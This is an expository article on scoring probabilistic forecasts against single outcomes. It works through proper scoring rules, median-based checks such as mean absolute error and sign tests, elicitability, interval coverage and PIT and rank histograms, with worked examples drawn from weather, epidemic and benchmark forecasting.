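# Scoring a probabilistic forecast against one observed outcome per period: median checks, divergence measures and their limits

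## A distribution is forecast, one number is observed

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution over the possible values of a future quantity, while an ordinary forecast gives a single value. Weather services issue probabilistic forecasts for temperature, wind and rain, the Bank of England issues them for inflation, and epidemiologists and financial risk managers also rely on them. Meteorologists use the term "forecast verification" for checking forecasts against what later happened, while statisticians and economists mostly say "forecast evaluation". Checking a single-value forecast can begin with subtracting it from the outcome, but this doesn't work for a probabilistic forecast because the forecast is a whole distribution and the outcome is one number.

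### The predictive distribution

For each period $t$, such as a day, season or quarter, a forecaster issues a probability distribution $F_t$, called the predictive distribution. The single value $y_t$ then observed in that period is called the realisation, or outcome.

Suppose a forecaster describes tomorrow's maximum temperature by a normal distribution with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The cumulative distribution function, $F_t(x)$, gives the probability that the outcome is at most $x$. For this forecast, $F_t(20) = 0.50$ and $F_t(22) = 0.84$, which leaves a 16% chance of a maximum above 22 °C. The density, $f_t(x)$, is the slope of that function and is high where the forecaster expects the outcome to fall. It is about 0.199 per degree at 20 °C and 0.065 per degree at 23 °C. A density must be multiplied by a width to give a probability, so the chance of a maximum within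 a 0.1 °C band around 23 °C is about 0.0065.

A quantile maps a probability to a value. The quantile at level $p$ is the value that the outcome has probability $p$ of falling at or below. In the example, the 10% quantile is 17.4 °C and the 90% quantile is 22.6 °C, so the outcome has an 80% probability of falling between them. The median is the 50% quantile, which is 20 °C here. The mean equals the median in a normal distribution, but for a lopsided quantity such as daily rainfall, a small chance of very heavy rain pulls the mean above the median.

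The temperature observed that day is 23 °C. This is 3 °C above the forecast median, where the cumulative distribution function is 0.93 and the density is about a third of its peak. These values are easy to compute, but we can't yet judge from them whether the forecast was good.

### The true distribution and the prequential principle

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives a framework for defining a good forecast. In each period, the forecaster issues a distribution $F_t$, and the outcome $y_t$ is a random draw from $G_t$, the true distribution of the process that produces the outcomes. The ideal forecaster issues $F_t = G_t$ in every period. No forecaster can do better, because the framework assumes that forecasters have no information beyond what $G_t$ already reflects. The index $t$ usually stands for time, but it can also stand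 for places or patients.

Nobody observes $G_t$, which "remains hypothetical", as Gneiting and colleagues put it. Some theories of forecasting do without it and treat nature as a player who announces outcomes. It is still useful because supposing a particular $G_t$ lets us work out which forecast would do best under a given method of comparison, and whether that forecast is $G_t$ itself.

In practice, an evaluator has only the forecasts and the outcomes. The statistician Philip Dawid therefore proposed the prequential principle in 1984, that a forecaster should be judged only on the pairs $(F_t, y_t)$. The evaluation should not depend on whether $F_t$ came from an expert's intuition or a statistical algorithm, or on what the forecaster would have said in circumstances that never arose.

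That last clause excludes more than it seems to. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of rain. Both say 50% for Monday, it rains, and both then say 90% for Tuesday. Had Monday been dry, the first would have said 10% for Tuesday and the second would still have said 90%. On Sunday, therefore, the first forecaster's overall probability of rain on Tuesday was $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, and the second's was 0.9. An evaluator who compares Tuesday's weather with these overall probabilities will rate the two forecasters differently, although they issued the same forecasts and saw the same weather. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, give the general form of this comparison as a violation of the principle. The significance level of a test can also violate it, since it may depend on the probabilities the forecaster gave to histories that did not happen. For suitable test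 statistics, though, they show that this dependence fades as the number of periods grows.

### Why one outcome is not enough

A reading of 23 °C is consistent with the forecast in the example, but also with a normal distribution centred on 23 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and with one centred on 15 °C with a standard deviation of 6 °C. Any distribution with some density at 23 °C could have produced it. A single outcome can refute a forecast outright only if it falls in a range to which the forecast gave no probability, and it can never show that the forecast distribution was right. Even a surprising outcome is weak evidence against the forecast in the example, because if that forecast is correct, the temperature will miss the median by 3 °C or more on about 13% of such days. We also cannot repeat the day to see what other outcomes $G_t$ might have produced.

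*Forecast verification*, a reference website written by meteorologists, accordingly warns that "it is difficult to verify a single probabilistic forecast" and works with sets of forecasts instead. Using many places in the same period produces a set quickly, but the results can mislead. Mason (2012), in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, considers ten locations that were all given an 80% chance of above-median rainfall in one season. If six of the ten turn out wet, the forecasts were not necessarily overconfident, because an 80% forecast for a station refers to the many occasions on which that station gets an 80% forecast, not to the share of stations that will be wet in one season. Neighbouring stations also share their weather, so ten stations in one season may provide very few independent outcomes. For a single season, Mason thinks it is more informative to examine the atmosphere that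 the forecasting model simulated. This is useful advice, but it does not judge the forecast against the observed outcome.

So judgement needs many periods, but each period has its own $G_t$, and no two outcomes need come from the same distribution. We can still combine them by comparing each outcome with its own forecast and then adding up the differences. Suppose an event either happens ($y_t = 1$) or does not ($y_t = 0$), and its forecast probability is $p_t$. If each $p_t$ is correct given what has happened so far, the difference $y_t - p_t$ has an expected value of zero, whatever the value of $p_t$. Its variance is $p_t(1 - p_t)$, which is never more than one quarter. The average difference over $n$ periods therefore has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, even if no two forecasts are alike.

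Dawid and Vovk build formal criteria on this. The average difference should tend to zero, and the total difference, divided by its standard deviation, should look like a draw from a standard normal distribution once the sum of the variances is large enough. For a forecast of a whole distribution, the same reasoning works with any bounded function of the outcome, such as an indicator of whether the temperature passed 25 °C. The evaluator compares the function's actual value with its expected value under $F_t$.

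In a fictional record from Mason, a forecaster gives probabilities for each year from 2001 to 2010 that seasonal rainfall will be below normal, normal or above normal. The probability of above-normal rain varies between 20% and 55%, and the ten values sum to 3.2, so about three such years would be expected if the forecasts were correct. There were six. The yearly variances sum to 2.08, giving a standard deviation of 1.44, so the observed count is about 1.9 standard deviations above the expected one. The ten years together give some reason to suspect the forecasts, which no single year would have done, but not enough to reject them.

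*Forecast verification* cautions that a pooled sample can hide variations in performance and lean towards the conditions that were most common. A forecaster who runs too high every winter and too low every summer may look fine over the year. Splitting the record by season exposes the fault but leaves fewer cases in each part, and some fields have few to begin with. When Mason wrote, hardly any seasonal forecasting service had more than about two decades of history, and most issued forecasts no more than once a month.

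### Three kinds of comparison

The simplest way to compare a distribution with a number is to reduce the distribution to a number first. For each period, the evaluator compares a summary of $F_t$, such as its median or 90% quantile, with $y_t$. The error of the median is the most familiar result.

An evaluator can instead compare the whole forecast distribution $F_t$ with $y_t$, which gives one number per period that can be averaged across periods. Scoring rules do this. A divergence, which is a non-negative measure of how far apart two distributions are, can do the same if the evaluator treats the outcome as a point mass, a distribution with all its probability on $y_t$.

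The remaining option is a pooled comparison, in which the evaluator averages the predictive distributions over all periods and compares the result with the histogram of all outcomes. This is attractive because both are proper distributions with some spread, but it does not compare each forecast with its own outcome.

In *Verification*, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) distinguish scoring rules, which are for individual events, from divergence functions, which compare a predictive distribution with the empirical distribution of a series of events. Calculating a divergence between one forecast and one outcome therefore applies a tool meant for a series to a single observation.

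### Scoring rules and propriety

A scoring rule is a function $S(F, y)$ that gives a penalty to the predictive distribution $F$ once the outcome $y$ is known. Lower is better. (Some authors, among them Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, and then every inequality turns round.) If outcomes come from a distribution $G$, the expected penalty of issuing $F$ is

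$$S(F, G) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim G}\,[S(F, y)].$$

The rule is proper if

$$S(G, G) \le S(F, G) \quad \text{for all } F \text{ and } G,$$

and strictly proper if equality holds only when $F = G$. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of this condition, in 1956. One can read $G$ as the true distribution, in which case the inequality means that no forecast beats the truth on average. One can also read it as the forecaster's private belief, and then it means that the forecaster has nothing to gain by reporting something else.

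It is easy to write down a rule that fails. Let the event be rain tomorrow, let $p$ be the reported probability, and let the penalty be the distance $|p - y|$ between the report and the outcome. This looks fair: the closer the report was to what happened, the smaller the penalty. Now take a forecaster who believes that the probability of rain is 0.7. The expected penalty for reporting $p$ is

$$0.7\,(1 - p) + 0.3\,p = 0.7 - 0.4\,p,$$

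which falls steadily as $p$ rises. The honest report of 0.7 costs 0.42 on average and a report of 1 costs 0.30, so the forecaster does best by announcing certain rain. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, state the general result for this rule: the best report is 1 if the believed probability is above one half and 0 if it is below, whatever its exact size. Squaring the distance removes the temptation. The expected penalty is then 0.21 for the honest report and 0.30 for certainty, and no report does better than 0.7.

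It also matters whether a rule is strictly proper. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that misclassification error is proper but not strictly proper. Under this rule, the penalty is 1 if the report is above one half and the event does not occur, or below one half and it does, and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is 0.7, reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all have an expected penalty of 0.3. An honest forecaster can't reduce the expected penalty by misreporting, but the rule can't distinguish that forecaster from a wildly overconfident one.

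Analysts often fit a statistical model by choosing the parameters with the lowest average score on past data. Under the absolute-distance rule, this pushes the model towards false certainty even if no one is trying to game the score. Proper scoring rules also work when each period has its own distribution. Since the expected penalty in period $t$ is lowest at $F_t = G_t$, the expected average over all periods is lowest for the forecaster who matches $G_t$ each time. Waghmare and Ziegel note that comparing forecasters by their average scores has a justification even when the forecasts and outcomes do not follow a stable pattern over time.

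### Five artificial forecasters

Nobody can check a method's results against $G_t$ with real data, but it is possible in an invented example. Gneiting and colleagues give one that is small enough to calculate by hand. Here $N(m, v)$ is the normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. In each period, a number $\mu_t$ is drawn from $N(0, 1)$, and then the outcome $y_t$ is drawn from $G_t = N(\mu_t, 1)$. In weather forecasting, $\mu_t$ would represent everything a forecaster could know about today's atmosphere, and the remaining variance of 1 would represent what nobody can predict. The two variances add, so the outcomes over many periods together follow $N(0, 2)$.

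Five forecasters work in this world. The last column of the table shows what each might issue in a period when $\mu_t = 1$.

| Forecaster | Predictive distribution $F_t$ | Example with $\mu_t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $N(\mu_t, 1)$ | $N(1, 1)$ |
| Climatological | $N(0, 2)$ in every period | $N(0, 2)$ |
| Unfocused | Equal mixture of $N(\mu_t, 1)$ and $N(\mu_t + \tau_t, 1)$, where $\tau_t$ is 1 or −1 with probability ½ each | With $\tau_t = 1$: equal mixture of $N(1, 1)$ and $N(2, 1)$ |
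| Hamill's | $N(\mu_t + \delta_t, \sigma_t^2)$, where $(\delta_t, \sigma_t^2)$ is (½, 1), (−½, 1) or (0, 1.69) with probability ⅓ each | With (−½, 1): $N(0.5, 1)$ |
| Sign-biased | $N(-\mu_t, 1)$ | $N(-1, 1)$ |

The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu_t$ and issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, like a weather service quoting the historical record for the date. The unfocused forecaster knows $\mu_t$ but blends in a second distribution, shifted up or down by a coin toss. Hamill's forecaster is named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, who published an example of this type in 2001. Gneiting and colleagues describe it as a master who assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students: one always forecasts too high, one too low, and one issues too wide a distribution. The sign-biased forecaster also knows $\mu_t$ but always reverses its sign. The random numbers $\tau_t$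 and $(\delta_t, \sigma_t^2)$ are independent of $\mu_t$, of each other and from one period to the next.

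## Comparing the forecast's median with the outcome

The median $m_t$ of a predictive distribution $F_t$ is a single number in the same units as the outcome, so an evaluator can compare the two directly. One way is to measure the distance between them and average it over $n$ periods, which gives the mean absolute error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |m_t - y_t|.$$

The other check is to ignore how far the outcome is from the median and count how often it falls below. If the medians are right, this should happen in about half of the periods.

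The two checks can rank forecasters in opposite orders. If a temperature forecaster's median is 0.5 °C too high every day, the mean absolute error is only 0.5 °C, but every outcome falls below the median. Another forecaster's median is 5 °C too high on half of the days and 5 °C too low on the rest. Half of the outcomes fall below that median, as they should, but the mean absolute error is 5 °C.

The frequency also has a known target of one half, which the mean absolute error lacks. If tomorrow's maximum temperature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 °C, even a forecaster who knows that distribution will miss by about 1.6 °C on average. The same average miss would be poor in a place where the temperature hardly changes. The mean absolute error is therefore mainly useful for comparing forecasters over the same periods.

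### Why the median has the smallest absolute error

Suppose the outcome has a continuous distribution $G$ and the forecaster names a single value $x$. Now raise $x$ by a tiny amount. The error grows by that amount if the outcome is below $x$, which has probability $G(x)$, and shrinks by it if the outcome is above $x$. The expected absolute error therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}\,|x - y| = G(x) - (1 - G(x)) = 2G(x) - 1.$$

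This is negative when $G(x)$ is below one half and positive when it is above, so the expected error is lowest at the median. Only the probability on each side of $x$ matters here, not how far away the outcomes lie.

Squared error works differently. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(x - y)^2 = \text{Var}(y) + (x - \mathbb{E}\,y)^2,$$

and since the forecaster can't do anything about the variance, the best report is the mean.

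Suppose rainfall is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 14 mm, so the median is 2 mm and the mean is 4 mm. Reporting the median gives a lower expected absolute error than reporting the mean (3.2 mm against 4.0 mm), but a higher expected squared error (30 mm² against 26 mm²).

A slightly wrong median raises the expected absolute error very little. With a normal distribution, a median that is off by a quarter of a standard deviation raises it by only 3%. Being off by half a standard deviation raises it by 12%, and by a full standard deviation, 46%.

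### Consistent scoring functions

Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the general rule behind these examples. A scoring function $S(x, y)$ is a penalty for naming the single value $x$ when the outcome is $y$. Let $T(F)$ be some summary of a distribution $F$, such as its mean or median. The scoring function is consistent for $T$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim F}\,[S(T(F), y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{y \sim F}\,[S(x, y)] \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } F,$$

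and strictly consistent if no value other than $T(F)$ does equally well. (A distribution can have more than one median, and then any of them will do.) Absolute error is consistent for the median and squared error for the mean.

Absolute error is consistent for the median, and so is $|g(x) - g(y)|$ for any increasing function $g$. An epidemiologist can therefore take logarithms of case counts before calculating absolute errors, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts the same in a small outbreak as in a large one, and the median is still the best report. Dividing the absolute error by the outcome, as many businesses do to get a percentage error, changes the best report to the median of a different distribution, which gives extra weight to small outcomes.

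Gneiting shows the effect of a mismatch with a simulated asset price. The price on day $t$ is $y_t = Z_t^2$, where $Z_t$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma_t^2 = 0.75\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.2y_{t-1} + 0.05$. A large price one day therefore makes a large price more likely the next day, and in the long run $\sigma_t^2$ averages 1. Three forecasters each report one value a day. The statistician knows the process and the current variance, and reports the true mean, $\sigma_t^2$. The optimist always reports 5 and the pessimist always reports 0.05. The table gives their average errors over 100,000 days, along with the best report for each error measure and the error Gneiting found for that report.

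| Error measure | Statistician | Optimist | Pessimist | Best report | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, $(x-y)^2$ | 5.07 | 22.73 | 7.61 | $\sigma_t^2$, the mean | 5.07 |
| Absolute, $\lvert x-y \rvert$ | 0.97 | 4.35 | 0.96 | $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$, the median | 0.86 |
| Absolute percentage, $\lvert x-y \rvert / y$ | 258,000 | 1,396,000 | 14,000 | As close to zero as possible | 1.00 |
| Relative, $\lvert x-y \rvert / x$ | 0.97 | 0.87 | 19.24 | $2.366\,\sigma_t^2$ | 0.75 |

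The pessimist, who always forecasts 0.05, has a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, who knows everything there is to know about the next day. This isn't a fluke of the simulation. The outcome is the square of a normal variable, so its distribution is very lopsided, and its mean, which the statistician reports, lies well above its median. The expected absolute error of that report is 0.968 times the variance. If the statistician reports the median instead, the error falls to 0.86 and the pessimist is clearly behind.

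Counting how often the price falls below each forecast would have shown that both forecasts are poor medians. The price falls below the statistician's forecast on 68% of days. On a day when $\sigma_t^2 = 1$, it has only an 18% chance of falling below the pessimist's.

Gneiting concludes that it is not meaningful to ask for an unspecified "best" forecast and then apply some error measure to it. The evaluator should either tell forecasters the measure in advance or ask for a particular summary and use a measure consistent for it. A forecaster who issues a full distribution avoids most of this problem, because the evaluator can read off whichever summary the measure requires.

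A summary of a distribution is elicitable if at least one scoring function is strictly consistent for it. The mean and median are elicitable, but the variance is not. If one report is best under two different distributions, it must also be best under any mixture of them, because the expected penalty under the mixture is a weighted average of the other two. A quantity that is certain to be 0 has a variance of zero, and so does a quantity that is certain to be 1. Zero would therefore have to be the best report for an equal mixture of the two, but the variance of that mixture is one quarter. Gneiting proves that conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk that averages the losses in the worst cases, is not elicitable either, for the same reason. An evaluator can therefore score a forecaster's median against single outcomes, but not a stated variance on its own.

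### Counting outcomes below the median

If each median is correct given everything known when the forecaster issued it, the next outcome has a 50% chance of falling below it, whatever happened before. For forecasts one period ahead, outcomes therefore fall below or above their medians like tosses of a fair coin, even if the distribution differs every period. The number of outcomes below the median in $n$ periods, $B$, follows a binomial distribution with probability one half. Comparing $B$ with that distribution is a sign test.

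With 20 periods we expect 10 outcomes below the median. The probability of 5 or fewer is

$$\frac{1 + 20 + 190 + 1140 + 4845 + 15504}{2^{20}} = 0.021,$$

and the probability of 15 or more is the same. A test that rejects the forecasts in either case will wrongly reject correct medians 4.1% of the time, which is just inside the customary 5%. Rejecting at 6 and 14 as well would raise this to 11.5%.

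The test often misses real faults. Suppose the medians are too high, so that each outcome has a 70% chance of falling below its median. With normal distributions, this happens if each median is about half a standard deviation too high, or 1 °C in the temperature example. With 20 periods, the test rejects such forecasts only about 42% of the time. It rejects them 13% of the time if the chance of falling below the median is 60%, and 80% of the time if that chance is also 80%. When Mason wrote, the longest records that seasonal forecasting services had were about 20 seasons, which means many services could have issued noticeably biased medians without failing this test. With 50 periods, the test rejects forecasts with a 70% chance about 78% of the time.

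These figures assume that the periods are independent. A forecaster who issues a four-week-ahead forecast every week makes each one before knowing how the last few turned out, so one unexpected surge can put several outcomes in a row above their medians. The record then contains less information than the same number of independent periods would.

When a quantity often takes exactly the same value, outcomes may not split evenly around the correct median. For example, if 60% of days are dry, the correct median for daily rainfall is zero, and no outcome can fall below it. In such cases, no more than half of the outcomes should fall below the median and no more than half above it.

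### The rest of the distribution

If one forecaster issues $N(0, 1)$ in every period and another issues $N(0, 100)$, both medians are 0. Whatever the outcomes are, the two medians have the same absolute error in every period and the same number of outcomes below them, so these checks can't distinguish the forecasters, even with a longer record. Yet the first forecaster gives a 0.1% chance of an outcome above 3 and the second gives a 38% chance, a difference that would matter to anyone deciding whether to prepare for such an outcome.

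The same applies to any two distributions with a common median. The frequency check uses only whether the probability integral transform $F_t(y_t)$ is below one half, and the absolute error depends on $F_t$ only through $m_t$. As a score for the whole distribution, $|m_t - y_t|$ is therefore proper but not strictly proper, since every other distribution with the right median has the same expected score as the true one.

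### The five forecasters

We can calculate how each of the five artificial forecasters would do on both checks. The outcome is $y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is drawn from $N(0, 1)$. In each case the difference between outcome and median is normal or a mixture of normals. If it has mean $d$ and standard deviation $s$, its expected absolute size is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-d^2/(2s^2)} + d\,\bigl(2\Phi(d/s) - 1\bigr),$$

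where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When $d = 0$ this is simply $0.798\,s$.

| Forecaster | Median | Outcome minus median | Share of outcomes below median | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $\mu_t$ | $N(0, 1)$ | 50% | 0.80 |
| Hamill's | $\mu_t + \delta_t$ | $N(-½, 1)$, $N(½, 1)$ or $N(0, 1)$, equally often | 50% | 0.86 |
| Unfocused | $\mu_t + \tau_t/2$ | $N(-½, 1)$ or $N(½, 1)$, equally often | 50% | 0.90 |
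| Climatological | 0 | $N(0, 2)$ | 50% | 1.13 |
| Sign-biased | $-\mu_t$ | $N(0, 5)$ | 50% | 1.78 |

All five forecasters pass the frequency check. The unfocused forecaster's median is half a unit too high or too low in every period, so the chance of an outcome below it is either 69% or 31%, which average to 50%. The sign-biased forecaster gets the direction wrong every time but still has half of the outcomes on each side of its median.

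Splitting the record can reveal a fault of this kind. When the sign-biased forecaster's median is below zero, 85% of outcomes lie above it, and when the median is above zero, 85% lie below it. An evaluator can find this from the forecasts and outcomes alone. The climatological forecast never changes, so the evaluator has to split its record using outside information. If $\mu_t$ were available, the evaluator would find that 75% of outcomes lie above the median in periods when $\mu_t$ is positive.

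Mean absolute error ranks the ideal forecaster first and gives each of the others a different score, but only because their faults move the median. When Hamill's forecaster issues too wide a distribution, the median is still right, and the expected error is 0.80, the same as the ideal forecaster's. Hamill's forecaster has a higher overall error only because its forecasts are too high or too low in other periods. A sixth forecaster who issued $N(\mu_t, 100)$ every time would tie for first place.

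### Where forecasters use the median's error

Despite this, researchers in several fields routinely report the median's error. One such field is the testing of time-series foundation models, large models that forecast new series without first training on them. GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 55 datasets from fields such as energy, sales and healthcare, uses the mean absolute scaled error. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) defines this as the mean absolute error of the predicted median divided by the average absolute change from one observation to the next. The division removes the units, so results for electricity demand and shop sales can be averaged together.

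*It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure in a newer benchmark of 98 tasks, and divides it again by the result of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. A model in *t0* (2026) scores 0.665 on these tasks, so its errors are on average about a third smaller than the naive forecast's.

Epidemiologists use mean absolute error in forecast hubs, which collect forecasts from many teams and usually combine them into an ensemble. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) lists it as one of the two main measures of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub and calls it "simple and interpretable". *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* applies it to forecasts of influenza hospital admissions in the United States, and *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural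 Networks* (2025) applies it to forecasts of weekly influenza-like illness in Italy. The hubs' other main measure is the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS. One of its terms is the median's absolute error, as *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) explains.

This comparison is popular for good reasons. A hospital manager can understand an average miss of 40 admissions without knowing any statistics. The median is also easy to obtain. Nine of the twelve models that Qiao and colleagues tested produce quantiles, including the median, rather than a full distribution. Calculating a mean from these would require assumptions about the tails beyond the outermost quantiles.

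The median is also robust to changes in a distribution's tails, which Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, points out generally change the mean. Similarly, a single large miss raises the mean absolute error less than it raises the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. If a forecaster misses by 1 in nineteen weeks and by 20 in the twentieth, perhaps because of a reporting error, the mean absolute error is 1.95 and the root mean squared error is 4.6.

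Users don't always want a robust measure. At the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where Taggart works, a team had to choose a measure for public temperature forecasts. Based on anecdotal evidence, the team judged that people would prefer five errors of 1 °C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4 °C. Mean absolute error ranks these the other way, giving the first set 1.0 and the second 0.8. Squared error matches the preference, but it also rates errors of 9 °C and 0 °C as slightly worse than errors of 8 °C and 4 °C, which the team thought was wrong. The bureau chose Huber loss, which grows like squared error for small errors and like absolute error for large ones.

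Squared error is the wrong measure for a forecast's median, because the mean minimises expected squared error. Some researchers still use it this way. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) defines the root mean squared error of epidemic forecasts in terms of their medians, and *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) does the same, on the grounds that its models were also fitted using squared error. Suppose next week's case count has a median of 100 and its natural logarithm is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, which makes the mean 113. A forecaster with the correct median has an expected squared error whose root is 61.8, while one whose median is 13% too high gets a slightly better score of 60.4.

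The opposite mismatch also occurs. Gneiting and colleagues compared methods for forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest, and for two of them calculated the absolute error of the predictive mean. Their best method had an error of 1.34 metres per second, against 1.53 for a standard time-series model. The distributions were close to symmetric, so using the median would probably have changed little.

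Even with the right measure, a low error can be hard to interpret. Qiao and colleagues found that models often predict a nearly flat line for highly variable series and still get competitive scores. In one of their examples, the forecast missed the spikes altogether but had a seemingly good scaled error of 0.662.

A flat line can be the correct median forecast. Suppose a series jumps to 10 on a random 20% of days and is 0 on the rest. The median is 0 every day, and its mean absolute error is 2. A forecast that predicts spikes at the right frequency but on random days has an error of 3.2, so the flat line rightly scores better. But its error would be the same whether the forecast distribution gave a spike a 20% chance or no chance at all.

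Real forecasts show the same gap between a good median and a good distribution. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, tested a range of probabilistic methods and found that quite different models can come out best depending on whether they are judged by accuracy, calibration or sharpness. RespiCast, a European hub set up in 2023, forecasts respiratory illness in 26 countries up to four weeks ahead. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) reports that, over two winters, the hub's ensemble had lower absolute errors in most countries and forecasting rounds than a baseline that repeats the last observed value. But its prediction intervals were generally somewhat too narrow, which could be detected only by counting how often outcomes fell inside them.

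## Checking every quantile: interval coverage and the probability integral transform

The count that tests a forecaster's medians also works for any other quantile. If the 90% quantiles are right, about 90% of outcomes will fall at or below them. Repeating the count at many levels tests the spread and shape of the forecast distributions as well as their centres.

### Interval coverage

Forecasters often publish a pair of quantiles as a prediction interval. The central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. For the earlier temperature forecast, with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, that is 16.7 °C to 23.3 °C. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and it should be close to 90% for 90% intervals.

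Coverage can be right at one level and wrong at another. When Gneiting and colleagues evaluated 5,136 forecasts of wind speed, a standard time-series model's 90% intervals contained 90.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%. The model's distributions were too spread out in the middle, which a check of the 90% intervals alone would have missed.

Checking the coverage of central intervals at every level can also miss a one-sided fault. Suppose the outcome is the rainfall from the heavier of two independent storms, but the forecaster issues the distribution $F$ for a single storm. The probability that both storms bring at most $x$ is $F(x)^2$, so the outcome falls between the 5% and 95% quantiles of $F$ with probability $0.95^2 - 0.05^2 = 0.90$. Every other central interval also has exactly the right coverage, yet only 25% of outcomes fall below the forecast median.

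### The probability integral transform

Instead of choosing a level and counting, an evaluator can find the level at which each outcome fell. This is the probability integral transform, or PIT:

$$u_t = F_t(y_t).$$

If the temperature in the example turns out to be 23 °C, the PIT is 0.93. An outcome is at or below the quantile at level $p$ exactly when $u_t \le p$, so a histogram of the PITs gives the counts for all levels. For example, the coverage of the 90% intervals is the share of PITs between 0.05 and 0.95. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) shows that folding the PITs around their midpoint gives the coverage of every central interval. Folding also discards the direction of each miss, which is why interval coverage did not reveal the storm forecaster's fault.

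If a forecast is correct and its distribution is continuous and strictly increasing, its PIT is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For any level $p$,

$$P(u_t \le p) = P\bigl(y_t \le F_t^{-1}(p)\bigr) = G_t\bigl(F_t^{-1}(p)\bigr) = p,$$

where the last step uses $F_t = G_t$. This is true whatever $G_t$ is, so outcomes from quite different distributions can go into one histogram, which should be roughly flat. Forecasters with this property are probabilistically calibrated.

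The proof requires a small adjustment to the PIT for quantities such as daily rainfall. If a forecast gives a 60% chance of no rain each day, every dry day has a PIT of exactly 0.6. The evaluator instead draws a random number between 0 and 0.6 for each dry day, which makes the PIT of a correct forecast uniform again.

Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 bins adequate for most PIT histograms. With 10 bins and 20 periods, a correct forecaster would average two PITs per bin, with a standard deviation of 1.3, so the histogram is likely to look uneven.

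### Rank histograms

Weather services usually issue an ensemble, a set of single-value forecasts produced by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, give 20 to 50 runs as typical. The evaluator sorts the $m$ values and ranks the outcome among them, from 1 if it is below them all to $m + 1$ if it is above them all. If the outcome behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the ensemble, all $m + 1$ ranks are equally likely, so a histogram of the ranks should be flat, like a PIT histogram. Even with a perfect 20-member ensemble, the outcome will fall outside the ensemble's range in 2 out of 21 periods on average.

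Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe a reliability index that summarises either histogram in one number. It is the sum of the absolute differences between each bar's share of the outcomes and the share it should have. The index is zero for a perfectly flat histogram, but it does not show what kind of fault made a histogram uneven.

### What the shapes mean

The shape of the histogram gives a clue to the fault. If a forecast is wrong, the density of its PIT at level $u$ is

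$$\frac{g_t(x)}{f_t(x)}, \qquad x = F_t^{-1}(u),$$

where $g_t$ is the true density, as Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, explain. The histogram is therefore high wherever the forecaster gave too little probability. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen illustrate the common shapes with 100,000 simulated outcomes from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the share of PITs that theory predicts in parts of the histogram for three of their faulty forecasts.

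| Forecast | Lowest tenth | Middle two tenths | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Mean too high by 0.5 | 22% | 18% | 4% | Slopes down to the right |
| Standard deviation 0.75 instead of 1 | 17% | 15% | 17% | U |
| Standard deviation 2 instead of 1 | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Hump |

Combining forecasts can cause a hump in the PIT histogram. The variance of a mixture of distributions includes the differences between their means, so a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is generally too wide, as Wu and Griffin note.

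A U shape is harder to interpret. In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), Hamill warns against reading these histograms uncritically. One complication is measurement error, which he says evaluators should allow for. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives the true temperature a standard deviation of 2 °C, but the thermometer adds an independent error of standard deviation 1 °C. The 90% intervals will then contain only 86% of the readings, and the histogram will be slightly U-shaped.

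The sign-biased forecaster, whose distributions have the right variance but are centred on $-\mu_t$ instead of $\mu_t$, also produces a U-shaped PIT histogram despite passing the median check. The PIT depends on how far each outcome falls from the median as well as on which side. The difference between the outcome and the forecast median has a variance of 5, while the forecast distribution has a variance of only 1. As a result, 28% of PITs are in the lowest tenth and 28% in the highest, and the 90% intervals contain only 54% of outcomes.

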